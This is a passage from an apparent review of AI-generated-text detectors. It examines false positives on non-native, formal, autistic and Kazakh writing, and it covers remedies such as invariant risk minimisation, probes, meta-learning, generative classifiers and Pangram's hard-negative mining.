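Detectors can also fail when human writing differs from the human examples in their training data. Those examples cover only some kinds of writing, so a false positive rate measured on one group of writers may not hold for another.

A change of language is an extreme case. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh text. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and had an AUROC of 0.292, so it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text. When the researchers set the thresholds of zero-shot detectors on Kazakh human text, aiming for an FPR of 1%, the detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new Kazakh human text but missed much of the machine text.

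### Essays by non-native writers

The best-known evidence of false accusations concerns people who write in English as a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors in March 2023, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.AI and OpenAI's 2019 detector. The non-native sample was 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test, from a Chinese education forum, all dating from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The comparison sample was 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

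On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, or 97.8%. (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, wrongly gives this as the rate of a single detector.)

All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, about 20% of the sample. If their errors had been independent, we would expect them all to flag at most 3% (0.612⁷ ≈ 0.03). The detectors evidently tend to make the same mistakes, so a second detector's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

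The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, and Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made them predictable. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native. Perplexity rose, and the average share flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When ChatGPT instead simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

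This is good evidence that wording affects whether the detectors flag an essay. It also means that they flagged fewer TOEFL essays after a machine had helped to write them. The result for the American essays is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had rewritten them and the detectors may have flagged some of them for its style.

### Are the groups comparable?

The two groups of essays differ in much more than the writers' first language. One is exam practice, the other is schoolwork by children of about 13 or 14, and their subjects differ. These differences may explain some of the gap of 56 percentage points. Liang and colleagues call the work a pilot study with small samples, and note that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2.

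*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) compared more similar texts, using 72 abstracts of articles published by 2021. Half were by native and half by non-native authors, with equal numbers from each of nine journals. GPTZero flagged none of them. ZeroGPT flagged 7 of the 36 native abstracts and 5 of the 36 non-native ones, while a tool called DetectGPT flagged 10 native and 13 non-native abstracts. Neither group was consistently flagged more often, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate gap. Published abstracts have also been through peer review and often editing, which may remove some of the differences found in student essays.

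Pratama classified authors by the country of their institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object to a similar study's use of this method because many researchers at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. Misclassifying them would tend to hide a real difference between the groups.

A gap did appear after language models polished the abstracts. GPTZero rated 25% of the polished non-native abstracts as entirely machine-written, compared with 11% of the native ones. However, each group's 72 polished abstracts came from only 36 originals, so the evidence is weaker than the number of texts suggests.

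Smirnov reaches a different conclusion about whose writing is most likely to be mistaken for machine text. The table shows how often an ELECTRA detector flagged several kinds of human writing, at a threshold that caught 90% of machine texts from a familiar domain.

| Human writing | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Formal essays by native writers | 8.0% |
| Academic prose | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
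| Reddit answers | 0.5% |
| Essays by non-native writers | about 0.1% |
| African-American English | about 0.1% |

By this measure, the detector is biased against formal prose but makes almost no errors on non-native English. The threshold may explain part of the conflict with Liang and colleagues' findings. In Smirnov's tests, the detector also flagged almost no text in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at the strict threshold, but it flagged 46.5% at the default one. Liang and colleagues used the verdicts detectors gave in ordinary use. Which group is wrongly flagged most often can therefore depend on the detector and its threshold, as well as on the writing.

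Autistic writers may also face a higher risk of being mistaken for machines. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) investigated reports that detectors often flag these writers. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar kinds of posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autistic forums and 1.5% from the general ones. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

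The difference is statistically significant but is only about five posts in a thousand. Perplexity was nearly the same in both groups, so predictability does not explain the difference. The topics of the posts might explain it. Also, nobody verified which writers were autistic.

### The same text before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids comparing different writers by comparing two versions of the same text. It uses 135,389 documents from Wordvice, an English editing company, each with an original version by a non-native writer and a version revised by a native-speaking editor. About half came from academic editing and 38% from admissions editing. Company rules allow editors to use AI to check grammar but not to rewrite text. Jeong works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how people view edited writing.

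Park and colleagues scored both versions with 13 detectors. The table gives results for eight of them on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022. Nearly all of these documents predate ChatGPT, so every flag on them counts as a false positive.

| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Machine score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa | Trained | 93.1% | Higher |
| RADAR | Trained | 88.3% | Lower |
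| MAGE | Trained | 16.7% | Lower |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | Higher |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | Higher |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | Lower |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | No clear change |
| Log-rank | Word statistics | 100.0% | Slightly higher |

The same editing made some detectors score documents as more machine-written and others score them as less so. For most detectors, heavier editing came with a larger change in the same direction, which supports the idea that the editing caused the change. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

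The exact sizes are less reliable because the paper gives two different sets of rates for the same years. In the second set, RADAR flags 75.8% of the originals and MAGE flags 21.9%. The directions are the same in both sets except for DiVeye, a zero-shot detector not shown in the table.

Some of the extreme rates are probably due more to the thresholds than to the writing. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. With that threshold, the log-rank detector flags a text if the average logarithm of its words' ranks among a language model's predictions is below 5.5, which corresponds to a typical rank of about 245. Almost any coherent text would meet that condition, so a rate of 100% is unsurprising.

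The result for Binoculars also needs checking. The printed conversion formula gives a higher machine score to a higher ratio, but in the usual definition a low ratio indicates machine text. The formula would be correct if Park and colleagues had inverted the ratio first, but they do not report whether they did.

A conversion cannot explain the rate of 93.1% for OpenAI's detector, because the study used the detector's probabilities directly. But the rate is hard to reconcile with other results for the same detector. Chambers and Kelley found that it flagged under 2% of Reddit posts. Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, ran it on 50 abstracts from leading medical journals, and the median probability of machine writing was 0.02%. Even at a threshold of 1.46%, it wrongly flagged only 6% of them.

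Non-native English is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the detector still flagged 93.9% of the documents after native speakers had edited them. The study may have swapped the probabilities of the two classes, which would turn an FPR of about 7% into one of 93%. This is speculation. Machine-written texts would have exposed such a mistake, but the study included none.

The study is therefore stronger evidence of differences in how detectors respond to the same editing than of how often any one detector mistakes non-native researchers' writing for machine text.

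### Why does editing have opposite effects?

In Smirnov's experiment, minimal grammar corrections raised the machine scores of essays by non-native writers. Park and colleagues found that scores rose with some detectors but fell with MAGE and RADAR.

The type of edit may be part of the explanation. Correcting "he go" to "he goes" replaces an improbable word with a probable one, which makes the text more predictable. Replacing a common word with a rarer, more precise one can make the text less predictable, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Wordvice's editors made both kinds of edit. In a sample of their edits, 66% were of mixed types and only 16% were purely grammatical.

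But MAGE evidently responds to something else as well. After editing, all four of the study's simple word statistics moved toward greater predictability, while MAGE's score fell.

A second possible explanation is that the detectors learned from different human texts. Editing makes a document less like casual forum answers and more like news or other edited prose, so its effect could depend on which kind of writing is more common in a detector's human examples. The main human reference in Smirnov's experiments is HC3, which contains informal answers, whereas MAGE's training data cover ten domains. This difference fits the opposite directions of the results, but neither study tested the explanation. A direct test would train the same encoder on each kind of human text and then score the same edits.

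Park and colleagues report that purely grammatical edits very slightly lowered the machine score from OpenAI's detector, which conflicts with Smirnov's finding. The conflict would disappear if the study did swap the detector's outputs.

### Has human writing changed since 2023?

The human texts in many training sets date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because texts that old were almost certainly written by people. Those texts may no longer represent human writing if people have begun to write more like language models, by using the models or by picking up their style.

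In *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) describe their comparison of letters published in a dermatology journal in 2020 and 2024. Among letters by authors from three Asian countries where English is not the main language, those from 2024 were more likely to be flagged as AI-assisted. These authors may have absorbed the style of language models, or they may have used one. When the researchers had AI polish the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the year or the authors' background, so even limited use of a language model could explain the increase.

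The Wordvice documents do not show a general movement toward machine style. OpenAI's detector flagged 92.7% of the originals from 2018–2022 and 96.4% of those from 2023–2025, but the share flagged by MAGE fell from 21.9% to 10.1%. Editing changed most detectors' scores less in the later period. Park and colleagues suggest that highly polished language has become more common. The company's customers may also have changed, since the later period has about half as many documents per year. People who still pay for a human editor may write differently from those who now use a chatbot.

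Smirnov found that, with formality held constant, informal human texts from 2009 and 2023 were about equally easy to distinguish from machine text. But the comparison ends in 2023, so it barely reaches the period in question.

There is little evidence that people who write without AI have changed their style. A good test would be to compare recent essays written under supervision, without access to a language model, with similar essays from before 2023.

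If style has changed, a detector trained on old texts may have learned patterns that no longer hold, even though the labels on those texts are still correct. Suppose a phrase once appeared in 1% of human texts and 20% of machine texts. With equal numbers of each, a text containing the phrase had a 95% chance of being machine-written. If 10% of human texts now contain it, the chance is 67%, but the detector would still treat the phrase as strong evidence of machine writing.

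Newer texts collected as human writing create a different problem, because some may be partly or wholly machine-written. Suppose this is true of 10 of the 100 texts that a developer has labelled as human. If the developer sets the threshold to flag only 1 of the 100, the detector can catch at most 1 of the 10 machine texts. The FPR would then appear to be 1%, but the true-positive rate would be at most 10%.

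Mixed authorship makes the labels less clear. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* calls the division into human and AI writing "excessively dualistic". If a student writes an essay and a model corrects it, whether the essay counts as human depends on how "human" is defined, as with the polished texts in MIRAGE.

### How many flags are correct?

A detector with an FPR of 1% that checks 900 human and 100 machine texts will flag 9 of the human texts. If it also catches 90 of the machine texts, 90 of its 99 flags (91%) are correct. The table shows the same calculation with rates from the studies above and with Smirnov's result for the ELECTRA detector, which flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. Every calculation assumes that the detector catches 90% of machine texts.

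| Human writing | FPR | Human texts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative target | 1% | 9 | 91% |
| American eighth-graders' essays | 5.2% | 47 | 66% |
| *New York Times* articles | 33.5% | 302 | 23% |
| TOEFL essays | 61.2% | 551 | 14% |

The overall FPR can hide a much higher rate for one group of writers. Suppose that the detector has an FPR of 1% for 800 of the 900 human writers and 61% for the other 100. It flags 8 people in the larger group and 61 in the smaller one. The overall FPR is below 8%, but the smaller group, 11% of the human writers, receives 88% of the false flags.

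Honest writers are more likely to be falsely flagged when several of their texts are checked. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false-positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays. With four essays and a false-positive rate of 1% per essay, about 3.9% of honest applicants would receive at least one false flag if the errors were independent. If a person's style causes the errors, fewer applicants would be affected, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly, so a second flag on the same writer would be weak evidence that the first was correct.

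## Which remedies make classifiers hold up better, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to make classifiers more robust by changing the training data, the training objective or the number of weights that training adjusts. They have also adapted trained classifiers using a few labelled texts from the new source. Most of these remedies have a drawback, such as lower accuracy on familiar text or the need for extra labels or more computing. Much of the evidence comes from images or from tasks such as toxicity classification, and researchers have tried only some of the methods on detectors of machine-written text.

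### Broader and paired training data

One remedy is to train on more sources, so that fewer texts are unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues found that pooling three benchmarks helped in some cases but did not close the gap on the fourth. Their best pooled detector, which balanced the training texts across six broad kinds of writing, beat the best single-source detector on MIRAGE (an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.828) and matched it on peer reviews.

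Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) got better results in *READER* with a much broader training collection. Their detector is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes a short explanation before its verdict. They trained it first on about 20,000 explanations by GPT-5, keeping only those that reached the correct verdict, and then on 77,000 texts with labels alone. The machine texts came from eight generators. On legal texts, emails and customer complaints rewritten by four new generators, it averaged 91% to 94% accuracy, depending on the generator. The best competing detector averaged 76% to 88%, although it had trained on other text by the same generators.

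Su and colleagues report that writing an explanation improves accuracy, but their comparison does not include an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on the same texts, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from the data and how much from the explanations. Accuracy on emails was only about 85%, and almost identical for all four generators. The human emails were the same each time, so most of the errors were probably on those. If all the errors were on human emails, the detector wrongly flagged about 30% of them.

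Counterfactual examples are a more targeted addition. These pairs of texts differ in what determines the label but are otherwise as similar as possible, so a shortcut shared by both texts cannot predict the label. The HANS-like pairs that McCoy and colleagues added to BERT's training data similarly removed the word-overlap shortcut, but BERT also learned a new one about passive sentences from them. Adversarial training, which adds examples that a model misclassified, also has narrow effects.

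For a detector, a suitable pair would be a human text and a machine version of the same text. The MIRAGE training set consists of 500 such pairs, in which GPT-3.5 polished the human original. The pairing might help explain why the detector trained on this set ranked texts from two other benchmarks so well, since it could not use a text's subject to predict the label during training. Nobody has tested that explanation by training on the same texts without the pairing.

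### Probing before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning distorts pretrained features because the new head starts with poor weights, a simple remedy is to train the head first. The developer trains a linear probe on the frozen encoder, then uses it as the initial head and fine-tunes all the weights. Training the probe takes little extra compute, and the finished classifier needs no more compute to run.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests on ten image datasets, this procedure scored on average 1 percentage point higher than ordinary fine-tuning in-distribution and 10 points higher out-of-distribution, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. It also helped on a very mild shift, where ordinary fine-tuning had done better than a probe alone.

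There is less evidence for text. Tomihari and Sato found that training a probe before fine-tuning gave higher accuracy with RoBERTa, and Chen and colleagues found that it restored part of the encoder's ability to recognise new styles. But the procedure protects pretrained features whether or not they are the right ones, and if the probe has learned a shortcut, fine-tuning starts from it.

### Training for the worst group

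Standard training minimises the average loss, so a classifier can do badly on a small group of texts at little cost. A method called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over classifiers f: max over groups g of (average loss of f on group g)

Koh and colleagues used this method to raise worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments by 14 points, to 70.0%. It requires someone to identify the groups in advance and label every training text by group.

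Other methods try to find the difficult texts automatically. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the training texts the first got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased classifier alongside the main one and uses its errors to choose which texts to emphasise. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested both on Civil Comments without using any group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 53.3% with standard training, 55.6% with JTT and 49.4% with Learning from Failure. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments at equal rates beat both methods, at 58.1%.

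These models started from random weights, whereas Koh and colleagues used a pretrained encoder, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the gain was much larger in the study that used group labels. For detectors, though, the writers most at risk may belong to a group that nobody thought to label or that is missing from the training data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between training sources to find shortcuts without anyone having to name them. The developer divides the training texts into "environments", such as websites or years. A cue that predicts the label equally well in every environment is more likely to keep working elsewhere than one whose reliability varies.

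The ideal version looks for features Φ and a single head w that is the best possible head for those features in every environment e. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) for every e

This is too hard to compute directly. The practical version treats Φ(x) as the classifier's raw score, multiplies it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and measures how much the loss would change if w moved:

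minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The second term is a penalty, weighted by the constant λ. It is zero only if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment.

For example, suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in another, while a stable cue agrees in 75% of the texts in both. A classifier that uses only the shortcut does best on the pooled texts with a confidence of 80%. That is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the derivatives are 0.139 and −0.139. The total loss is 1.00 and the squared derivatives add up to 0.038. A classifier that uses only the stable cue has a higher loss, 1.12, but its penalty is zero. Ordinary training therefore selects the shortcut. With λ = 10, the shortcut's total rises to 1.38, so training selects the stable cue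 instead.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on text. They created shortcuts in three datasets: book reviews, news stories and film descriptions. In one test, they inserted a word linked to the label before common words such as "the". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test texts. They also added noise to a fifth of the labels, which made the genuine evidence less reliable.

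With ordinary training, accuracy on the book reviews fell from 81.4% in-distribution to 11.7% out-of-distribution, compared with a fall from 75.8% to 67.2% with invariant risk minimization (IRM). Across three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut, IRM raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 7 to 58 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

The method also helped with a naturally occurring shortcut. From a set of biographies, Grunenwald and colleagues chose pairs of professions, one mostly male and the other mostly female. They sampled the training texts so that gender matched the usual pattern in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43% to 79%. But for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

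Gains were much smaller when the shortcut was rare. The researchers added the names of two actors to 5% of film reviews, one mostly to positive reviews, the other mostly to negative ones. With λ = 10, accuracy on the test reviews rose from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, misleading names did much less damage, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. A developer therefore has to choose λ without knowing how harmful the shortcut will be.

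These tests suit IRM unusually well. The shortcut varies between environments by design, the test reverses it in most cases, and the encoder stays fixed, so IRM trains only a linear head. Earlier results with natural environments are less encouraging. Koh and colleagues found that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on the WILDS datasets, and an earlier study of natural language inference found little benefit when the environments were MNLI's genres. If a shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM cannot distinguish it from a stable cue. A fully fine-tuned model may also be flexible enough to make the penalty small without learning a better rule.

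### Generative classifiers

Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(y|x) ∝ P(y) P(x|y)

Li and colleagues built one for text by training a small language model from scratch, with a special token for the correct label at the start of each text. To classify a new comment, they run the model once with the "toxic" token and once with the "non-toxic" token, and choose the label that makes the words more probable:

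log P(x|y) = Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), y)

Suppose the log-probability of a comment is −100 with the toxic token and −103 with the other. The comment is then about 20 times as probable with the toxic token. The probability that it is toxic is 95% if the two labels are equally common, and 69% if only one comment in ten is toxic.

A generative classifier might rely less on shortcuts because it has to predict every word, so it can keep learning from a text after a shortcut gives the right label, when an ordinary classifier would learn little more. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the training signal from comments that fit the shortcut soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one.

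On Civil Comments, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, the highest of any method in the study. Its in-distribution accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training, so its error rate was roughly twice as high. An ordinary classifier with the same architecture as the generative one scored 91.4% in-distribution and 35.7% on the worst group, so the difference between those two comes from the training objective rather than the architecture. Civil Comments was the only text dataset in the study, and Koh and colleagues' pretrained classifier, after worst-group training, did better than the generative classifier on both measures.

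Generative classifiers are attractive for detection because they compare P(x|machine) with P(x|human), while a pure typicality score leaves out P(x|human). Smirnov tried something similar by fine-tuning GPT-2 on human writing to estimate the missing probability. With the best weighting of the two probabilities, AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for separating machine text from *New York Times* articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for separating it from formal essays. But in Smirnov's view, this kind of correction gives up some ability to detect new generators.

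In a simplified theoretical model with artificial data, the generative approach did better than the ordinary approach only when the useful feature predicted the label consistently. When that feature became noisier, the generative approach did worse, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. People and machines can write the same sentence, so detection may be one of the noisier cases, where the generative approach does worse.

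### Fewer weights to train

A linear probe has too few adjustable weights to learn many of the narrow cues that a fully fine-tuned detector can learn. Quaremba and colleagues ran texts through an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters and recorded its internal state at the last token. They reduced the state at each layer from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a linear classifier, the probe, on the result. The detector's score is the average of the classifiers' scores over all layers.

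They trained on 1,500 texts at a time and tested on other domains, languages, generators or writing tasks from the same benchmark. The probe beat the best of four trained detectors, including a fine-tuned RoBERTa, on all 16 test sets. For example, its average AUROC on scientific abstracts was 0.983, compared with 0.911 for RoBERTa.

The gains in AUROC range from 0.4 to 11.9 points and average 5.7, so the 11-point improvement given in the abstract is near the top of the range. The abstract also reports that fewer than 100 training texts are enough for nearly the best performance, but that result comes from a separate, in-distribution experiment. It does not show that 100 texts would produce the same gains on new sources.

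The two detectors also differ in model size, not just in the number of trained weights. The probe reads the features of a model about 64 times as large as the RoBERTa it is compared with. Better features could account for much of the gain, and measuring how much would require testing a fully fine-tuned Llama. The larger model also needs more compute to classify each text. The results are reported as AUROC, which does not show how many machine-written texts the probe would catch at a low false-positive rate.

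Smirnov also reports that, with about 25 labelled texts per class, a probe on a fixed encoder had an AUROC of 0.893 on new generators, compared with 0.831 for a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. With 50 per class, the probe reached 0.929. The probe had the advantage of labelled texts from the new source, while the fine-tuned detector had none from there.

When both methods were trained on the same data, full fine-tuning did better on four of the five architectures Smirnov tested. Quaremba and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because they used a larger model and much smaller training sets, which favour a method with few weights to adjust. In Smirnov's tests, then, training on 25 texts of the right kind helped more than training on 30,000 of another kind.

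The probe took few resources to adapt, but it was worse than the fine-tuned detector at recognising formal human writing. Its AUROC for separating machine text from formal essays was 0.74, compared with the detector's 0.97. Adding a few dozen formal essays to the probe's human examples corrected this without harming detection of text from new generators, but it shifted some of the false flags to other groups of writers.

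### Ten labelled texts per class

Some developers can get a few labelled texts from the domain where a detector will be used. Shen and colleagues prepared RoBERTa for this situation with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new domain.

They kept the encoder's own weights fixed and added small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters, which contain about 0.7% as many weights as the model. During preparation, the procedure repeatedly picks a training domain, adapts the adapters on 10 human and 10 machine texts, and measures the loss on other texts from that domain. It then changes the starting weights in the direction that would have reduced this loss. With one adaptation step, the two updates are

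θ′ = θ − η ∇L_S(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇L_Q(θ′)

Here θ is the starting weights, L_S is the loss on the 20 texts used to adapt, and L_Q is the loss on the others. The constants η and β set the step sizes. In the experiments, each adaptation took three steps, and the preparation ran for 2,000 rounds. For a new domain, the detector takes three more steps on 20 labelled texts.

Shen and colleagues then combined the adapted detector with the ordinary fine-tuned one. If p_f is the fine-tuned detector's probability that a machine wrote the text, and p_a the adapted detector's, the combined score is

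p = w p_f + (1 − w) p_a, with w = 2 |p_f − 0.5|

The weight w is 0 when the fine-tuned detector is undecided and 1 when it is certain. The researchers chose this formula because it worked best of the several they tried.

In the MAGE tests that hold out one domain at a time, the average TPR at 1% FPR was 58.8% for the fine-tuned detector, 62.5% for the adapted one and 69.0% for the combination. The largest gain was on creative stories, where the TPR rose from 55.2% to 83.2%. The paper reports an improvement in all ten domains, but its table shows a drop from 66.2% to 63.6% for answers from the ELI5 forum. When the researchers moved the detector from MAGE to HC3, adaptation alone reduced the TPR from 89.6% to 86.0%, and the combination raised it to 92.1%.

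The formula improves the ranking of texts more than their classification at the default threshold of 0.5. Suppose the fine-tuned detector gives both a human and a machine text a probability of 0.98, while the adapted detector gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The combined scores are 0.945 and 0.977, so the machine text now ranks higher, but both scores are still far above the threshold. Whenever the fine-tuned detector's probability, p_f, is at least 0.95, the combined score is at least 0.855. The default threshold would therefore still flag all 3,019 human texts that the fine-tuned detector confidently classified as machine-written.

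A developer has to find a higher threshold to benefit from the better ranking. The tests used 500 human texts from each new domain to set it, and ten would be far too few to locate a 1% false-positive rate. In the move to HC3, adapting with 5 labelled texts per class worked as well as adapting with 50. Developers are therefore more likely to run short of human texts for setting the threshold than of examples for adaptation. Each result comes from a single training run of the main detector.

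Ordinary fine-tuning on text from the new source can also work very well. Further training on the benchmark's validation texts raised a plain RoBERTa's accuracy on FAID's English-test essays from 72.7% to 91.5%.

### Separate experts for separate domains

In *DEER*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make better use of the training domains without any labelled text from the new domain. Their detector adds small networks, called experts, to RoBERTa. Some experts learn from only one training domain and others from all of them. A router estimates which experts will be most useful for each text.

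The router learns which experts to choose by trial and error. For each training text, its reward is the probability that the chosen experts give to the correct label, minus the probability they give to the wrong one. Subtracting the average reward over all choices shows whether this choice was better than the alternatives. For a new text, the detector combines the experts that the router rates highest.

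After training on five MAGE domains, DEER beat the strongest competing method on five other domains by an average of 2.9 points in F1 and 2.3 points in accuracy. Its average F1 was 85.7, compared with 79.9 for the same RoBERTa model without experts.

Most of that improvement comes from the experts rather than the learned router. When Ma and colleagues picked the domain at random for each text, the average F1 was still 84.2, so the experts provide about four of the six points and the router adds about one and a half. The system needs a domain label for every training text. Adding a new domain takes little compute, because training adjusts about 13 million weights instead of 125 million, and performance on the older domains drops only slightly.

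### Can a detector stop flagging formal prose?

These gains don't show whether a detector can recognise new generators without flagging formal human writing. Smirnov tried six families of methods on detectors built on ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and none stopped these false positives while preserving detection of new generators. The table shows some of the results. Thresholds differ between methods, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

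| Method | Encoder | Formal essays flagged | Detection of new generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the typicality axis | ELECTRA | Up 11 points | Unchanged |
| Penalising the link between score and perplexity | RoBERTa | 40% → 98% | AUROC 0.89 → 0.04 |
| IRM and similar objectives | ELECTRA | 91% → 88% | AUROC stays at 0.97 |
| IRM and similar objectives | RoBERTa | 96% → 98% | TPR 87% → 10% |
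| IRM and similar objectives | DeBERTa | 69% → 63% | TPR 88% → 78% |

The DeBERTa result looks like a modest success for formal essays, but the share of *New York Times* articles flagged rose from 34% to 77%. Combining detectors did not help. A weighted combination of eight detectors flagged 20% of the essays, compared with 8% for the best single detector.

IRM may fail here because it keeps whatever cue predicts the label across all the training generators. In Smirnov's account, that cue is typicality, which also causes the false flags.

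The penalty fails for a statistical reason. Let f be the detector's score and u a text's perplexity on a logarithmic scale. Their covariance over all the training texts has two parts:

cov(f, u) = (average covariance within groups) + (covariance between group averages)

A penalty that pushes the total to zero can do so by making the parts cancel, which may not lower the scores of formal writers. Smirnov therefore also penalised the relation within each group. This weakened the relation, but the average score of *New York Times* articles moved further toward the machine side. False flags depend more on that average than on how scores vary within the group.

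Labelled examples of formal human writing reduced the share of formal essays flagged from 68% to 42%, at a threshold that catches 90% of text from new generators. But labelling only essays by non-native writers raised that share to 72%, so a developer would need examples from every group whose writing the detector will classify. One way to find them is hard-negative mining, which retrains a detector on human texts it has wrongly flagged.

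### Why the negative result is not a theorem

In the main text of the paper, Smirnov describes the result as having "the structure of a theorem". A valid proof supports part of this, but only for detectors whose verdicts on human texts depend on a single number s, the text's position on the typicality axis.

Such a detector flags a text when s is at or above some threshold θ. Choosing the share of machine texts to catch fixes θ, and θ then fixes the false-positive rate for every group of writers. Rescaling the scores cannot change this, because it leaves their order the same. There is also a lower limit on the false-positive rate for formal writers:

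FPR ≥ TPR − δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the scores of machine texts and formal human texts on the axis. It is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0.6 and the detector catches 90% of machine texts, it must also flag at least 30% of formal human texts.

A detector that also uses other information can avoid this limit. Smirnov proves that other features can reduce the false flags while preserving detection of familiar generators, if those features separate the two kinds of text. Whether any such feature also works on new generators is an empirical question. Smirnov found none that did in the encoders and methods tested, but a different encoder might contain one. In an appendix, Smirnov concedes that the general claim "is not a theorem" and that proving it would require assuming the conclusion.

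Smirnov also compared 56 existing detectors and found none that was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising new generators. The two qualities had a correlation of −0.85, but the comparison left out 20 detectors that were poor at both, which by itself makes the correlation more negative. The closest detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on new generators and a fairness score of 0.4955, just below the cutoff of 0.5, so the finding that no detector had both qualities depends partly on the choice of cutoff.

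Results from Su and colleagues' broadly trained detector suggest that the conflict may not hold for every kind of formal prose. On passages from European Union laws and their machine rewrites, the detector made 3 errors in 300 classifications for each of two new generators and 13 for the hardest one. If the 150 human passages were the same each time, it wrongly flagged at most 2% of them and caught at least 91% of the machine versions from every generator. But legislation has a distinctive style that a rewrite may easily disturb, and the same detector appears to have done much worse on ordinary emails.

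## Do the best commercial detectors escape the problem?

Companies that sell detectors can train on far more human writing than most academic studies use. In independent tests, two leading products, Pangram and GPTZero, almost never flag human text, even the formal prose that many public detectors mistake for machine writing. But they miss much more machine text when a model imitates an author or rewrites a human draft.

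### How hard-negative mining works

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024), who work for Pangram's maker, describe how they trained the detector. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews, 7 million books and 3 million scientific papers. For each human text used in training, a language model wrote a matching text, which they call a synthetic mirror. For example, the mirror of a four-star restaurant review is a four-star review of the same restaurant with about the same number of words. The detector therefore can't use topic or length to tell human text from machine text.

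Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 texts per kind of writing, including mirrors. By then the detector classified most texts correctly and had little left to learn from them. Emi and Spero therefore searched for human texts that the detector still flagged as machine-written. This is called hard-negative mining, because human texts are the negative class and the misclassified ones are the hard negatives.

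The developers train a first detector on random human texts and their mirrors, then use it to score the whole pool of human documents. They take up to 10,000 false positives from each kind of writing, generate a mirror for each, add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, and train a new detector. They repeat the scoring and retraining until the new detector is no better than the last.

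Suppose the detector flags human-written summaries of court cases because they are formal. If the developers added only those summaries to its training data, the detector might learn that all such summaries are human. Adding their mirrors, machine-written summaries of the same cases, puts formal legal prose in both classes, so the detector has to find some other difference.

Labelled examples of formal human writing also reduced false flags in Smirnov's experiments, though examples from one group could shift the errors to another. Mining many kinds of writing should make such a shift less likely. But mining can correct errors only on writing in the pool, and Emi and Spero had 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few to mine.

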